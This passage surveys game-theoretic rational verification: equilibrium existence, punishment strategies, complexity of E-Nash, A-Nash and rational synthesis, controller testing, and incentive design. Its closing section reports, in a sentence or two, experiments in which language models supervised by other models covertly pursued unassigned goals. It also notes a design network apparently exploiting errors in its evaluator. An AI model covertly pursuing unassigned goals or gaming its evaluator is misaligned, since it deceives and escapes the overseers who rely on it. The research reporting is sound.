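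The answers to E-Nash and A-Nash can differ even in a tiny system, such as a peer-to-peer network example that goes back to Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig. In every round, each of two agents either uploads or downloads. A download succeeds only if the other agent uploads in the same round, and each agent wants to download successfully infinitely often. If they take turns, both achieve their goals, so this is an equilibrium. If both always download, neither ever succeeds, but this is also an equilibrium because an agent that starts uploading still gets nothing. So "both agents succeed" holds in some equilibria and fails in others. Two agents willing to share can also fail if both upload in the first round and alternate from then on, because they always upload and download at the same time. This profile is not an equilibrium, since either agent could achieve its goal by shifting its schedule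 by one round.

### Punishing an agent that deviates

Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2004 that an equilibrium always exists if agents take turns and their goals are ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the runs that satisfy them. All LTL goals are ω-regular. They also gave an algorithm that computes an equilibrium. Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, objected that this is often not enough, because the algorithm may return an equilibrium in which everyone loses even when there is another in which everyone wins. In Ummels's version of the problem, the input specifies which agents must win, which must lose, and which may do either.

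Since an algorithm cannot try every strategy profile, it can instead search for a run that is the outcome of an equilibrium. A simple condition determines which runs are. A *punishing strategy* against agent j is a joint strategy of all the other agents that keeps j from achieving its goal whatever j does. Let Punⱼ be the set of states from which the others have such a strategy. For a reachability goal Gⱼ, Punⱼ is the set of states that satisfy the ATL formula ⟨⟨everyone but j⟩⟩ always not Gⱼ, so the backward search for ATL computes it.

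A run is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every step, no agent j that loses on the run has an action that leads to a state outside Punⱼ while the other agents follow the run.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that a loser j has an action that leads to a state outside Punⱼ. From that state, whatever strategies the others follow, j has a reply that reaches its goal. So j gains by deviating, and the profile is not an equilibrium.

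The condition is also sufficient, because the agents can use it to build an equilibrium. Everyone follows the run as long as everyone else does. If a single agent j deviates, the others switch permanently to their punishing strategy against j. If j was losing, it ends up in Punⱼ and still loses, and if it was winning, it had nothing to gain by deviating. If two agents deviate at once, the others can do anything, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one agent. Game theorists had long used such threats to prove folk theorems about repeated games.

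Ummels studied turn-based games. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, state the condition for games with simultaneous moves, where j may be unable to force its goal even though the others cannot punish it. The condition depends only on whether the others can punish j, because their strategies are fixed and a deviating agent needs just one good reply to them, rather than a strategy that beats everything they might do.

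The construction also works only if the other agents can tell who deviated. Gutierrez and colleagues ensure this by letting strategies depend on the actions as well as the states. If agents see only the states, different deviations may look the same. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both lose on the planned run, and a deviation by either one leads to the same state d. In d, agent 3 must choose between left, where agent 1 reaches its goal, and right, where agent 2 does. If agent 3 knew who had deviated, it could punish that agent. Since it cannot know, one of the two will gain by deviating whatever agent 3 plans to do, so the run is not an equilibrium outcome.

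*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* solves this problem with a two-player *suspect game*. At each step, one player proposes a joint action. The other player either accepts the resulting state or picks a different one that a single agent could have caused. The suspects are the agents who could have caused every departure so far, and the proposer must ensure that no remaining suspect ends up better off than in the equilibrium. At the dock, the resulting state always shows which agent deviated, because deviations by agent 1 and agent 2 lead to different states. If agents cannot see the whole state, E-Nash is undecidable, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that this holds for both explicit and compact games.

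### The algorithm, applied to the dock

The condition gives an algorithm for reachability goals:

1. Choose a set W of winners.
2. For each agent j outside W, compute Punⱼ by solving the game between j and everyone else. Reject W if the initial state is not in Punⱼ.
3. In every state, delete each joint action that would let some loser j, by changing only its own action, take play outside Punⱼ. Leaving its action unchanged counts as one of its options.
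4. Search for a run from the initial state that uses only the remaining joint actions and visits the goal of every agent in W.

The losers' goals need no separate check in step 4, because Punⱼ contains no state in which j has reached its goal.

At the dock, agent 2 can keep agent 1 from being served by going immediately, so Pun₁ is {free, served 2, clash}. Likewise, Pun₂ is {free, served 1, clash}. The table shows what each agent could bring about alone in the state *free*, and which joint actions remain after step 3.

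| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | States agent 1 could reach | States agent 2 could reach | W = {1} | W = ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go, wait | served 1, free | served 1, clash | kept | deleted |
| wait, go | served 2, clash | served 2, free | deleted | deleted |
| go, go | clash, served 2 | clash, served 1 | kept | kept |
| wait, wait | free, served 1 | free, served 2 | deleted | deleted |

For W = {1}, only agent 2 loses. The algorithm deletes the two joint actions in which agent 1 waits, because agent 2 could then reach *served 2*. One of the two remaining joint actions, (*go, wait*), leads to *served 1*, where agent 1 has reached its goal, so the search succeeds. If agent 2 goes as well, it is punished by the resulting clash, and agent 1 has nothing more to do because *clash* is a final state.

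For W = ∅, neither agent may be able to win by deviating. The algorithm now deletes the joint action *go, wait*, because it would serve agent 1, which is supposed to lose. Only *go, go* is left, and the run that clashes in the first round and stays there is an equilibrium outcome. For W = {1, 2}, there are no losers, so the algorithm deletes nothing, but step 4 fails because no run visits both served states.

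### How hard the search is

Step 2 is no harder than the two-player games that it consists of. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in choosing W and finding a run that suits all the winners at once, and it depends on the goals. The problem is NP-complete for reachability goals in turn-based games. Ummels considered goals about what happens in the long run:

- With a *Büchi* goal, an agent wants play to visit a given set of states infinitely often.
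- With a *co-Büchi* goal, it wants play to leave a given set of states for good at some point.
- A *parity* goal is the winning condition of a parity game. Büchi and co-Büchi goals are special cases.

For all three, membership in NP follows from the characterisation. A short proof consists of the set of winners, a punishing strategy against each loser, and the set of states that the run visits infinitely often. The punishing strategies are short enough to include because they need only depend on the current state.

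Büchi goals are easier, and Ummels gives a polynomial-time algorithm for them. More visits never hurt an agent with such a goal, so the algorithm can find the winners without guessing. It starts with a maximal set of states in which play can get from any state to any other, and assumes that the run visits every state in it infinitely often. Any agent with no goal state in the set loses. The algorithm then removes the states from which a loser could force a win and splits the rest into smaller sets of the same kind.

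For co-Büchi goals, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses an agent's incentive to deviate as a test of consistency. It starts from a formula that is an AND of clauses, such as "X₁ or not X₂", and creates one agent for each variable plus an agent 0. Play cycles through the clauses forever. At each clause, agent 0 picks one of its literals (a variable or its negation). If it picks Xᵢ, agent i has no choice and play moves on to the next clause. If it picks "not Xᵢ", agent i can either let play continue or send it to a final state called the sink. Agent 0 wins if play never reaches the sink. Agent i wins if agent 0 picks Xᵢ only finitely often.

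Suppose agent 0 keeps picking Xᵢ and also picks "not Xᵢ" at some point. Agent i is losing, but it can then deviate and win by sending play to the sink, after which nobody picks Xᵢ again. So in an equilibrium where agent 0 wins, the literals it picks infinitely often do not contradict each other, and since they cover every clause, they give a satisfying assignment. Conversely, if a satisfying assignment exists, agent 0 can always pick literals that are true in it. If Xᵢ is true in the assignment, agent i never gets a chance to reach the sink, and if Xᵢ is false, agent i wins anyway. For the unsatisfiable formula "X₁ and not X₁", agent 0 has to pick both literals in turn, which lets agent 1 win by moving to the sink, so agent 0 cannot win in any equilibrium.

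This proof needs one agent for each variable. Ummels shows that for parity goals and a bounded number of agents, the problem is in UP ∩ co-UP, like ordinary two-player parity games, and so is unlikely to be NP-hard. The problem is therefore much easier with a few agents than with many, even if the few interact in complicated ways in a large state space. It is harder still if some moves are random. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that it is then undecidable whether there is an equilibrium with deterministic strategies whose payoffs lie in a given range.

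### Goals in temporal logic

Ummels's games are explicit graphs, with goals stated in terms of their vertices. Designers are more likely to write the goals as formulas and the agents as programs. In 2013, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge proposed a very simple model of this kind in *Iterated Boolean Games*. Each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has an LTL formula as its goal. In every round, all agents choose values for their variables at the same time, and the resulting infinite sequence of values determines which goals are satisfied. The model needs no transition table, because any agent may choose any values for its variables in any round.

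*From model checking to equilibrium checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) extended the approach to reactive modules, whose guarded commands restrict what an agent can do in a given state. The peer-to-peer network, for instance, needs one module per agent, each with two variables. Reactive modules are more convenient but don't raise the complexity class, since E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete in both models. *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, by Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, reduces the questions about reactive modules to whether an iterated Boolean game has an equilibrium.

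With LTL goals, an agent's prospects may depend on the past, so the punishment region is no longer a set of game states. If agent j's goal is "always (if request, then eventually grant)", it matters whether an earlier request is still waiting. The algorithm translates every goal into a deterministic parity automaton and runs all the automata alongside the game. A combined state consists of a game state and one state from each automaton, and it contains everything about the past that still matters. The punishment condition applies to these combined states. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes how to compute the regions by solving one two-player parity game for each agent. In agent j's game, the other agents choose their actions first and agent j replies.

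The high complexity comes almost entirely from the translation. As in LTL synthesis, the automata may have doubly exponentially many states, while the numbers in their parity conditions grow only exponentially. Known algorithms can solve parity games of this size in doubly exponential time. Trying all 2ᵏ possible sets of winners and writing out the states of a compact game each add only an exponential factor, which does not change the class. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues therefore give the same class, 2EXPTIME, for explicit and compact descriptions. For ATL, by contrast, moving from a table to reactive modules raises the complexity from P to EXPTIME.

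No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because LTL realizability reduces to E-Nash. Given a specification φ, the reduction uses two agents, the system with goal φ and the environment with goal "not φ". The system has a winning strategy exactly when φ holds in some equilibrium. If it has one, that strategy forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the environment, since the environment loses and cannot change that. Conversely, if φ holds in an equilibrium, the environment loses and cannot win by changing its strategy, so the system's strategy guarantees φ against every strategy of the environment. The proof that ATL* is 2EXPTIME-hard used a game of constant size in which two players set a fixed number of propositions. The same game works here, so the problem is no easier when the game is given as an explicit table.

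A-Nash, the problem of whether φ holds in every equilibrium, would not correctly test realizability on this two-agent game. If φ means "the two first picks match", the game is heads-or-tails, which has no equilibria, so the answer is yes even though the system cannot force a match. A-Nash is still as hard as E-Nash, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when "not φ" holds in none, and the complement of every problem in 2EXPTIME is also in 2EXPTIME.

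The heads-or-tails game also shows why Non-Emptiness is no easier than deciding whether an iterated Boolean game has an equilibrium that satisfies a formula φ. The reduction adds two agents who each pick heads or tails in the first round. One wins if φ holds or the picks match, and the other wins if φ holds or the picks differ. Both win when φ holds, but when it fails, one of them loses and could have won by switching its pick, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one in which φ holds.

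The double exponential comes from the goals, so restricting them can lower the complexity, to PSPACE or below for some useful fragments of LTL.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

The punishing strategies in these proofs are chosen without regard to what the punishers want. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, gives a small example. A game has three states, a, b and c. In a, agent 1 decides whether to stay or move to b. In b, agent 2 decides whether to stay or move to c, which is final. Both agents want to reach c. If agent 1 stays in a forever and agent 2 plans to stay in b, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 gains nothing by moving to b and agent 2 cannot affect a run that never reaches b. But if agent 1 did move to b, agent 2 would want to abandon its plan and move to c.

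A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such plans. It is a strategy profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that arise only if an agent deviates. In the example, the profile in which agent 1 stays is not subgame-perfect, because after a move to b, agent 2 would gain by changing its strategy. Subgame-perfect equilibria produce only the run from a through b to c.

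To find the runs that survive, an algorithm can label each state with the least payoff that the agent who moves there will accept. At first nobody demands anything. In each round, the algorithm raises every label to the best payoff that the agent can secure from that state, on the assumption that the others never punish in a way that rules out meeting their own current demands. Brice calls this operation the *negotiation function*. With payoff 1 for reaching c and 0 for missing it, the example gives these labels:

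| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, the others may still punish agent 1 however they like, so agent 1 can secure nothing from a. In round 2, agent 2 will no longer stay in b, because it can get 1 by moving, so agent 1 can also count on getting 1. A third round changes nothing. Staying in a forever, which yields 0, meets the labels of round 1 but not those of round 2. For parity goals in general, the runs that meet the labels of round 1 are the outcomes of Nash equilibria, and those that meet the final labels are the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

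Repeating the rounds until nothing changes can take exponential time. For parity goals, however, a short proof can skip the rounds and directly give labels that no further round would change, along with evidence that this is so. Deciding whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium with given winners exists was already known to be NP-hard and solvable in exponential time. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) recounts that the problem is in fact NP-complete, because these short proofs place it in NP. Ruling out empty threats therefore does not raise the complexity class.

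With reachability goals, the problem is PSPACE-complete if agents only care whether they reach their targets. Marie van den Bogaard and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is also PSPACE-complete if every agent wants to reach its target as quickly as possible. With a parity goal, no finite beginning of a run affects who wins, but an agent that has already reached its target in a reachability game no longer minds what happens and can credibly threaten anything. Which punishments are credible therefore depends on which agents have already won, and there are exponentially many possible sets of such agents.

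Subgame perfection does not rule out a clash at the dock. If both agents always go, they clash, but the profile is subgame-perfect because, after any history that ends in *free*, an agent that waits instead only lets the dock serve the other. No refinement that uses the same goals can exclude this profile, because under those goals a clash counts the same as any other way of losing.

The objection is more serious when strategies can change after a deviation. If the agents are programs that their owners cannot alter during a run, they will carry out even self-defeating punishments, and a Nash equilibrium based on such threats is stable. If owners can replace a program at any time, or if the agents replan at each step, only subgame-perfect equilibria are good predictions. Neither concept covers groups that deviate together. Brice's thesis also studies *strong secure equilibria*, in which no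 coalition can harm another agent without harming one of its own members, and shows that deciding whether one with given payoffs exists is PSPACE-complete for parity goals.

### How much memory an equilibrium needs

In an equilibrium based on punishment, the agents need memory to track where they are on the planned run, so that they notice a deviation, and then to remember whom to punish. Ummels showed that for parity goals, with k agents and n states, an automaton whose size is on the order of k·n can carry out the whole strategy profile. In these turn-based games, if any equilibrium, even a randomised one, has the required winners with certainty, then so does one with deterministic strategies and finite memory.

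For reachability goals, Main proves in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2023; journal version 2026) that memory quadratic in the number of agents is enough, however large the game is. From any equilibrium, one can construct another that uses only this much memory and is at least as good for every agent. With ten agents and a million states, this takes about a hundred memory states instead of about ten million. The same bound holds for safety goals, where an agent wants to stay within a given set of states, and for agents who want to reach a target at the lowest cost. For Büchi and co-Büchi goals, finite memory is still enough, but the bound must depend on the size of the game.

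*Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) shows that agents may need no memory if it does not matter who wins. It proves that every turn-based game with reachability and safety goals has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state, if agents may randomise. Its algorithm finds one in polynomial time. For reachability goals, the algorithm starts with a set of states that play cannot leave and in which play can get from any state to any other. If all agents there choose their moves at random, play visits every state in the set with probability 1. Agents with a target in the set therefore win, and the others cannot win there whatever they do. The algorithm then works backwards. If an agent can move to a state from which it wins, it does so. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes the agent's moves to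 states from which it is known to lose, as long as the agent has another move. These deletions may create a new set that play cannot leave, and the procedure repeats.

A game with six agents in a circle shows why agents may have to randomise to reach an equilibrium. Whoever holds a token passes it to one of the two neighbours. Every second agent wants the token to leave its neighbourhood, meaning itself and its two neighbours, at least once. The other three want it never to leave theirs. Suppose each agent always passes in the same direction, and the three who want the token to leave all pass it anticlockwise. The other three then do best by passing it clockwise, straight back. The token bounces between two agents forever, and any of the first three could win by passing clockwise instead. Alluwaym and colleagues show that the remaining arrangements of fixed directions are unstable too. If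 everyone passes at random, the token eventually visits all six agents, so the three who want it to leave win, and none of the others can prevent this alone.

The result extends to goals that depend only on which states play visits infinitely often, provided that for every winning set of such states, either all its subsets or all its supersets also win. Alluwaym and colleagues give a two-player game in which the losing sets have this property instead and no memoryless equilibrium exists, deterministic or randomised. It remains open whether deterministic memoryless equilibria always exist when all agents have reachability goals, or when all have safety goals. They do exist if play can never leave a target or an unsafe state after reaching it, even when a game mixes both kinds of goal.

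## Checking a controller against self-interested agents, 2009 to 2026

In the equilibria described so far, every agent acts in its own interest. But a designer usually controls at least one component, such as a server whose clients each want as much of its capacity as they can get. That component runs whatever program the designer installs, so only the other agents choose their strategies out of self-interest. The designer wants to know whether a specification φ holds once those agents have settled on their strategies.

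Brice compares two machines to show when this question is appropriate. A hospital elevator has to reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1, so its designer should check it against every possible behaviour. A self-driving car would fail such a check, because if all other drivers conspired to kill the passenger, the car's best strategy would be to stay locked in the garage. The car has to be safe among drivers who are trying to reach their own destinations.

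### Finding a controller

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) turned this into a computational problem. The input is an LTL formula φ for the controller and an LTL goal for each of the other agents. The output is a strategy profile whose outcome satisfies φ and in which no agent other than the controller can gain by changing its strategy alone. E-Nash would also require that the controller cannot gain this way, but here the designer fixes the controller's strategy.

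In the peer-to-peer network, two agents each upload or download in every round. A controller for one agent cannot guarantee a single successful download, because the other agent might never upload. But it can use the other agent's goal to its advantage by playing tit for tat, uploading in the first round and then copying the other agent's previous action. After the other agent downloads, the controller downloads until the other agent uploads, and in that round the controller's download succeeds. The other agent can therefore succeed infinitely often only if the controller does too.

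Fisman and colleagues show that rational synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria, subgame-perfect equilibria and *dominant strategies*, which are at least as good as any alternative whatever the other agents do. It is therefore in the same class as LTL realizability against a hostile environment, even though it takes the agents' goals into account. Their hardness proof needs a small repair. It reduces realizability to rational synthesis with a single other agent whose goal is always satisfied. Such an agent accepts any strategy the designer suggests, so the question becomes whether some run satisfies φ, which is only PSPACE-complete. The proof works if the agent's goal is instead "not φ", as in the reduction to E-Nash.

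In this *cooperative* form of the problem, the designer suggests an equilibrium and the agents adopt it. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, object that agents may choose another equilibrium that is just as good for them, and that the designer may be unable to send them a suggestion. In their *non-cooperative* form, the output is a strategy for the controller alone, and φ must hold in every equilibrium that the other agents could then reach.

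The two forms give different answers for the dock. Suppose agent 1 is the controller and the specification is "the dock serves agent 1". In the cooperative form, agent 1 goes in the first round and the designer suggests that agent 2 wait. Agent 2 accepts, since going would only cause a clash. In the non-cooperative form, no controller works. If agent 1 goes in the first round, agent 2 loses whatever it does, so causing a clash is as rational as waiting. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 can go and win, so the dock serves agent 2 in every equilibrium. A controller would work if agent 2 preferred losing without a clash to causing one, because agent 2 would then always wait when agent 1 goes.

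Agents that win can be just as unhelpful. If the controller needs p to happen eventually but an agent is equally satisfied by p or q, the agent may choose q. Kupferman and colleagues partly address this indifference by letting a goal assign an integer reward to each combination of LTL formulas that a run satisfies. They report that these rewards make neither form harder. They also allow equilibria that withstand deviations by groups of up to h agents, and the problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

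The upper bounds come from translating both forms of the problem into strategy logic. The cooperative form becomes "there are strategies for everyone such that the other agents are in equilibrium and φ holds". The non-cooperative form becomes "there is a strategy for the controller such that, for all strategies of the others, φ holds if they are in equilibrium". Both formulas alternate between "there is" and "for all" only once, which keeps model checking within doubly exponential time.

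The non-cooperative formula requires φ only in equilibrium. In one of Kupferman and colleagues' examples, a server decides in each round which of two clients may download. Its specification is that a client may download only if the other uploaded in the previous round, and that both clients upload infinitely often. Each client wants to download infinitely often. If the server allows every download that the rule permits, there is an equilibrium in which neither client ever uploads, because a client gains nothing by uploading alone. This equilibrium violates the specification, and Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution here.

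That argument rules out only this one server, and another one works. It lets both clients download for as long as both upload in every round. If one client is the first to miss a round, the server bars it forever and lets the other download in every round from then on, whether or not the rule permits it. If both miss their first round together, it bars both. A client that always uploads is therefore certain of its downloads, so both clients succeed in every equilibrium, meaning that neither ever misses a round. The server never breaks the download rule in equilibrium, but the clients keep uploading only because it would break the rule if one of them missed a round before the other. If the server must obey the rule in every run, the designer has to build the rule into the game instead of including it in φ, and then there is indeed no solution.

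When the game is an explicit graph with simple goals, the two forms differ in complexity. For games with simultaneous moves, *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (Condurache et al., 2017) shows that the non-cooperative form is PSPACE-complete for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals, while the cooperative form is in P for Büchi goals and in NP for the other three. The cooperative form needs only one suitable equilibrium, which often has a short description, whereas a non-cooperative controller must achieve its goal in every equilibrium that its strategy makes possible.

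*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) settled the complexity for most classical goals in turn-based games. With parity goals, the non-cooperative problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential time. If the other agents respond with subgame-perfect equilibria, the best known upper bound rises to doubly exponential time. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) obtains this bound from a three-player game with hidden information, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for reachability goals with a fixed number of agents. Subgame perfection can also make the cooperative form harder. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) proves that the cooperative form is NP-complete under Nash equilibria when every agent wants to reach its target as soon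 as possible. The corresponding problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is PSPACE-complete.

### Testing a controller that already exists

Often the designer already has a program and wants to know whether it is good enough. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies this problem. Given a game, a transducer for the controller, goals or payoffs for the other agents, and a payoff threshold for the controller, the task is to decide whether the controller's payoff exceeds the threshold in every equilibrium among the other agents.

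Their method builds the controller's memory into the game. Each state of the new game combines a state of the original game with an internal state of the transducer. Wherever the controller would choose a move, the new game keeps only the one the transducer specifies. The problem therefore becomes A-Nash, or its subgame-perfect counterpart, on a game only polynomially larger than the input.

At the dock, suppose agent 1 is the controller and uses the transducer for "wait in the first round, then always go". Agent 2 then faces this game:

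| Combined state | If agent 2 goes | If agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| *free*, controller about to wait | served 2 | *free*, controller about to go |
| *free*, controller about to go | clash | served 1 |

Agent 2 can win only by going in the first round, so it goes then in every equilibrium, and no clash occurs. The controller therefore passes the test for "no clash", but it would fail ordinary model checking because agent 2 could wait once and then go.

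A transducer may also leave some choices open, as a written protocol does when it permits several actions. For this case, Brice and colleagues add an agent that makes these choices and gets the same payoff whatever happens. Because this agent can never gain by deviating, the equilibria of the new game cover every way of following the protocol.

The complexity depends on what the other agents want.

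| Each agent wants to | Nash responses | Subgame-perfect responses |
|---|---|---|
| satisfy a parity condition | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| reach a target as soon as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| maximise its average reward per step | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| maximise its total reward, with later rewards discounted | at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem | at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
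| keep its energy from falling below zero | undecidable | undecidable |

For parity goals, checking a controller is in coNP because a single bad equilibrium with a short description proves that the controller fails. Non-cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-hard for the same goals, so checking a controller appears to be easier than finding one. According to Brice's thesis, the running time under subgame-perfect responses is polynomial in the size of the game if the numbers of agents and priorities are bounded.

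The *target discounted-sum problem* is to decide, given rational numbers a, b and t and a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, whether there is an infinite sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … of a's and b's such that u₀ + λu₁ + λ²u₂ + … equals t. Whether any algorithm can always decide this was still open when Brice wrote the thesis. There is, however, a procedure that eventually confirms every controller that passes but may run forever on those that fail.

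In an energy game, each move adds to or subtracts from an agent's store of a resource such as fuel or money, and the agent loses if the store falls below zero. The undecidability proof uses these stores as the memory of a machine with two counters. Such a machine can increase a counter, decrease it and test whether it is zero, which is enough for any computation. Two agents track each counter. If the run treats a counter as zero when it is not, one of them gains by deviating. If the run treats a zero counter as positive, the other runs out of energy and would have gained by deviating earlier. Therefore only correct simulations of the machine are equilibria, and deciding whether they all satisfy the specification would decide whether the machine halts.

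Under Nash responses, energy games still have a one-sided test for bad controllers. If a bad equilibrium exists, one with finite memory also exists, so a program that tries all finite-memory profiles will eventually detect a bad controller, though it never confirms a good one. Under subgame-perfect responses, this search can miss bad equilibria. Brice and colleagues give a game in which a certain player loses in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, but every such equilibrium needs infinite memory.

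### Controllers that pass because no equilibrium exists

A controller that must do well in every equilibrium meets that requirement automatically if no equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues call this the *temptation of chaos* and illustrate it with two agents, Alice and Bob, who take turns. Alice can leave, which ends the game and gives each of them an average reward of 1, or pass to Bob. Bob can leave, which ends the game and gives each of them 2, or pass back to Alice. If they pass forever, Alice averages 0 and Bob averages 3.

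This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Alice plans to leave at some later turn, Bob does better to leave just before it, since he gets 2 instead of 1. Alice should then pass at all her earlier turns to get 2 as well. So she can plan to leave at no more than one turn. After that turn, she always passes, so Bob passes forever to get 3. Alice then averages 0, although she could get 1 by leaving.

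Suppose this game also has a controller that makes no decisions and always receives 0. The controller passes the test for "the controller receives more than 1", and for every other threshold, because the game has no equilibrium in which it could fail.

In the turn-based games covered by the table, this happens only for average rewards with subgame-perfect responses. When moves are simultaneous, two agents playing matching pennies have no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so any controller alongside them passes the check.

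Synthesis makes the problem more serious, because the algorithm searches for controllers that pass and may find one that itself leaves an agent with no rational response. Brice's thesis describes a controller with infinite memory that rewards an agent for waiting before it makes a certain move. The reward grows the longer the agent waits, but an agent that waits forever gets none. However long the agent plans to wait, waiting one more round would be better, so it has no rational response. With discounted rewards, a rational response to a finite-memory controller always exists, which is a good reason to restrict synthesis to such controllers, called transducers.

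Brice and colleagues fix this by testing the controller against responses that are as close to rational as possible. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The revised test, *achaotic rational verification*, uses the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists and requires the controller to succeed in every ε-equilibrium for that value. For Alice and Bob, the smallest value is 1. In one such equilibrium, both always plan to leave. Bob cannot gain by deviating, and Alice gets 1 but could get 2 by passing. The controller receives 0 in this equilibrium, so it now correctly fails the test.

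The revised test is P^NP-complete for average rewards with subgame-perfect responses. Deciding whether an ε-equilibrium exists is in NP, and the smallest such ε has polynomially many digits, so binary search can find it with polynomially many NP queries. One more NP query determines whether some equilibrium at that ε is bad for the controller.

The repair is reasonable, but it depends on how the modeller measures payoffs. Multiplying one agent's rewards by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which responses count as nearly rational. If every agent either wins or loses, no deviation can gain more than 1, so when no exact equilibrium exists, as in heads or tails, the smallest ε is 1. Every response then counts as nearly rational, and the test becomes ordinary model checking, which seems the right fallback for a designer who cannot predict what the agents will do.

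Less is known about synthesizing controllers for these payoffs. Synthesis is at least as hard as testing, because the two problems are the same when the controller has no choices to make. It is therefore undecidable for energy games. For average rewards and several other agents, Brice lists as open whether any algorithm solves synthesis, with or without the repair. If the controller must have finite memory, a search can at least find one whenever one exists.

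### Changing the game

If a system has bad equilibria, its owner may be able to change the rules or the payoffs instead of the controller. Economists call this *mechanism design*. Suppose the dock's owner wants to prevent clashes and gives agent 1 priority whenever both agents go. Agent 1 can now secure its goal by going in the first round. The dock therefore serves agent 1 in every equilibrium and there are no clashes, but it never serves agent 2. The change passes the check for "no clash" because the specification included no requirement about agent 2.

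By contrast, if both agents have to pay a tax when they clash, *go, go* is no longer an equilibrium. In each remaining equilibrium, exactly one agent goes in the first round, and it can be either. Any tax above zero is enough, and in equilibrium nobody pays it. A subsidy for an agent that waits while the other goes has the same effect if it is worth less than being served, but the owner has to pay it every time. Neither measure can get both agents served, because the dock stops after serving one.

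An algorithm can find a suitable rule by trying every candidate and running A-Nash and Non-Emptiness on each changed game. If the rules have polynomial length, there are exponentially many of them. Each check already takes doubly exponential time with LTL goals, so the whole search is still in 2EXPTIME. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-hard, because Non-Emptiness is the special case where the only permitted rule leaves the game unchanged and the specification is "true". In turn-based games with parity goals, A-Nash is in coNP, and choosing among changes to the transitions is in Σ₂P, because it asks whether there is a rule under which every equilibrium satisfies the specification.

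The tax leaves the agents with a coordination problem. If both expect to be the one that goes, they clash and pay the tax. A traffic light that randomly signals one agent to go and the other to wait would help, and neither agent would gain by disobeying it. This is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent does better by ignoring the advice.

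Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train neural networks to design incentives for such equilibria. One network reads a description of a game and proposes payments or taxes. A second, trained beforehand, predicts the correlated equilibrium of the resulting game, which is used to measure how well the proposal serves the designer. The training signal passes back through the second network to improve the first. Thoma and colleagues avoid Nash equilibria because small changes in the payoffs can make them appear or vanish. Approximate correlated equilibria satisfy linear inequalities, and choosing the most random one gives a single prediction that varies smoothly enough for training.

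They tested this on one-shot games between two players with 2 to 16 actions each. In one task, an employer sees only the result of the players' work, worth between −5 and 5, and promises payments that depend on it. The second network estimated that the proposed contracts raised the employer's expected profit by 0.25 on average. An exact solver calculated a gain of 0.05 and showed that the contracts left the employer worse off in nearly half the games. In a scheduling task, taxes on the players shortened the time until the busiest machine finished by 0.34 according to the network, but by only 0.10 according to the solver.

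Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit errors in the second. Designers run the same risk when they tune incentives against any imperfect model of the agents. Even the exact solver evaluates only one equilibrium per game, so a good score does not rule out bad equilibria, whereas a positive answer to A-Nash would.

### Hidden actions and hidden goals

The employer in the contract task faces what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal delegates work to an agent that knows more than the principal and may want something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to systems in which a supervising language model hands out subtasks to other models. The supervisor does not see everything in the other models' context windows, cannot interpret their parameters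 and may never see their reasoning. The paper cites experiments in which models covertly pursued goals that nobody had assigned.

They distinguish *hidden action*, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, from *hidden information*, where the principal does not know what kind of agent it is dealing with. Their example of hidden action is a gold mine where hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from ⅓ to ⅔. On a fixed wage the worker has no reason to work hard, so the owner expects only $1,000 even if the wage is zero. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

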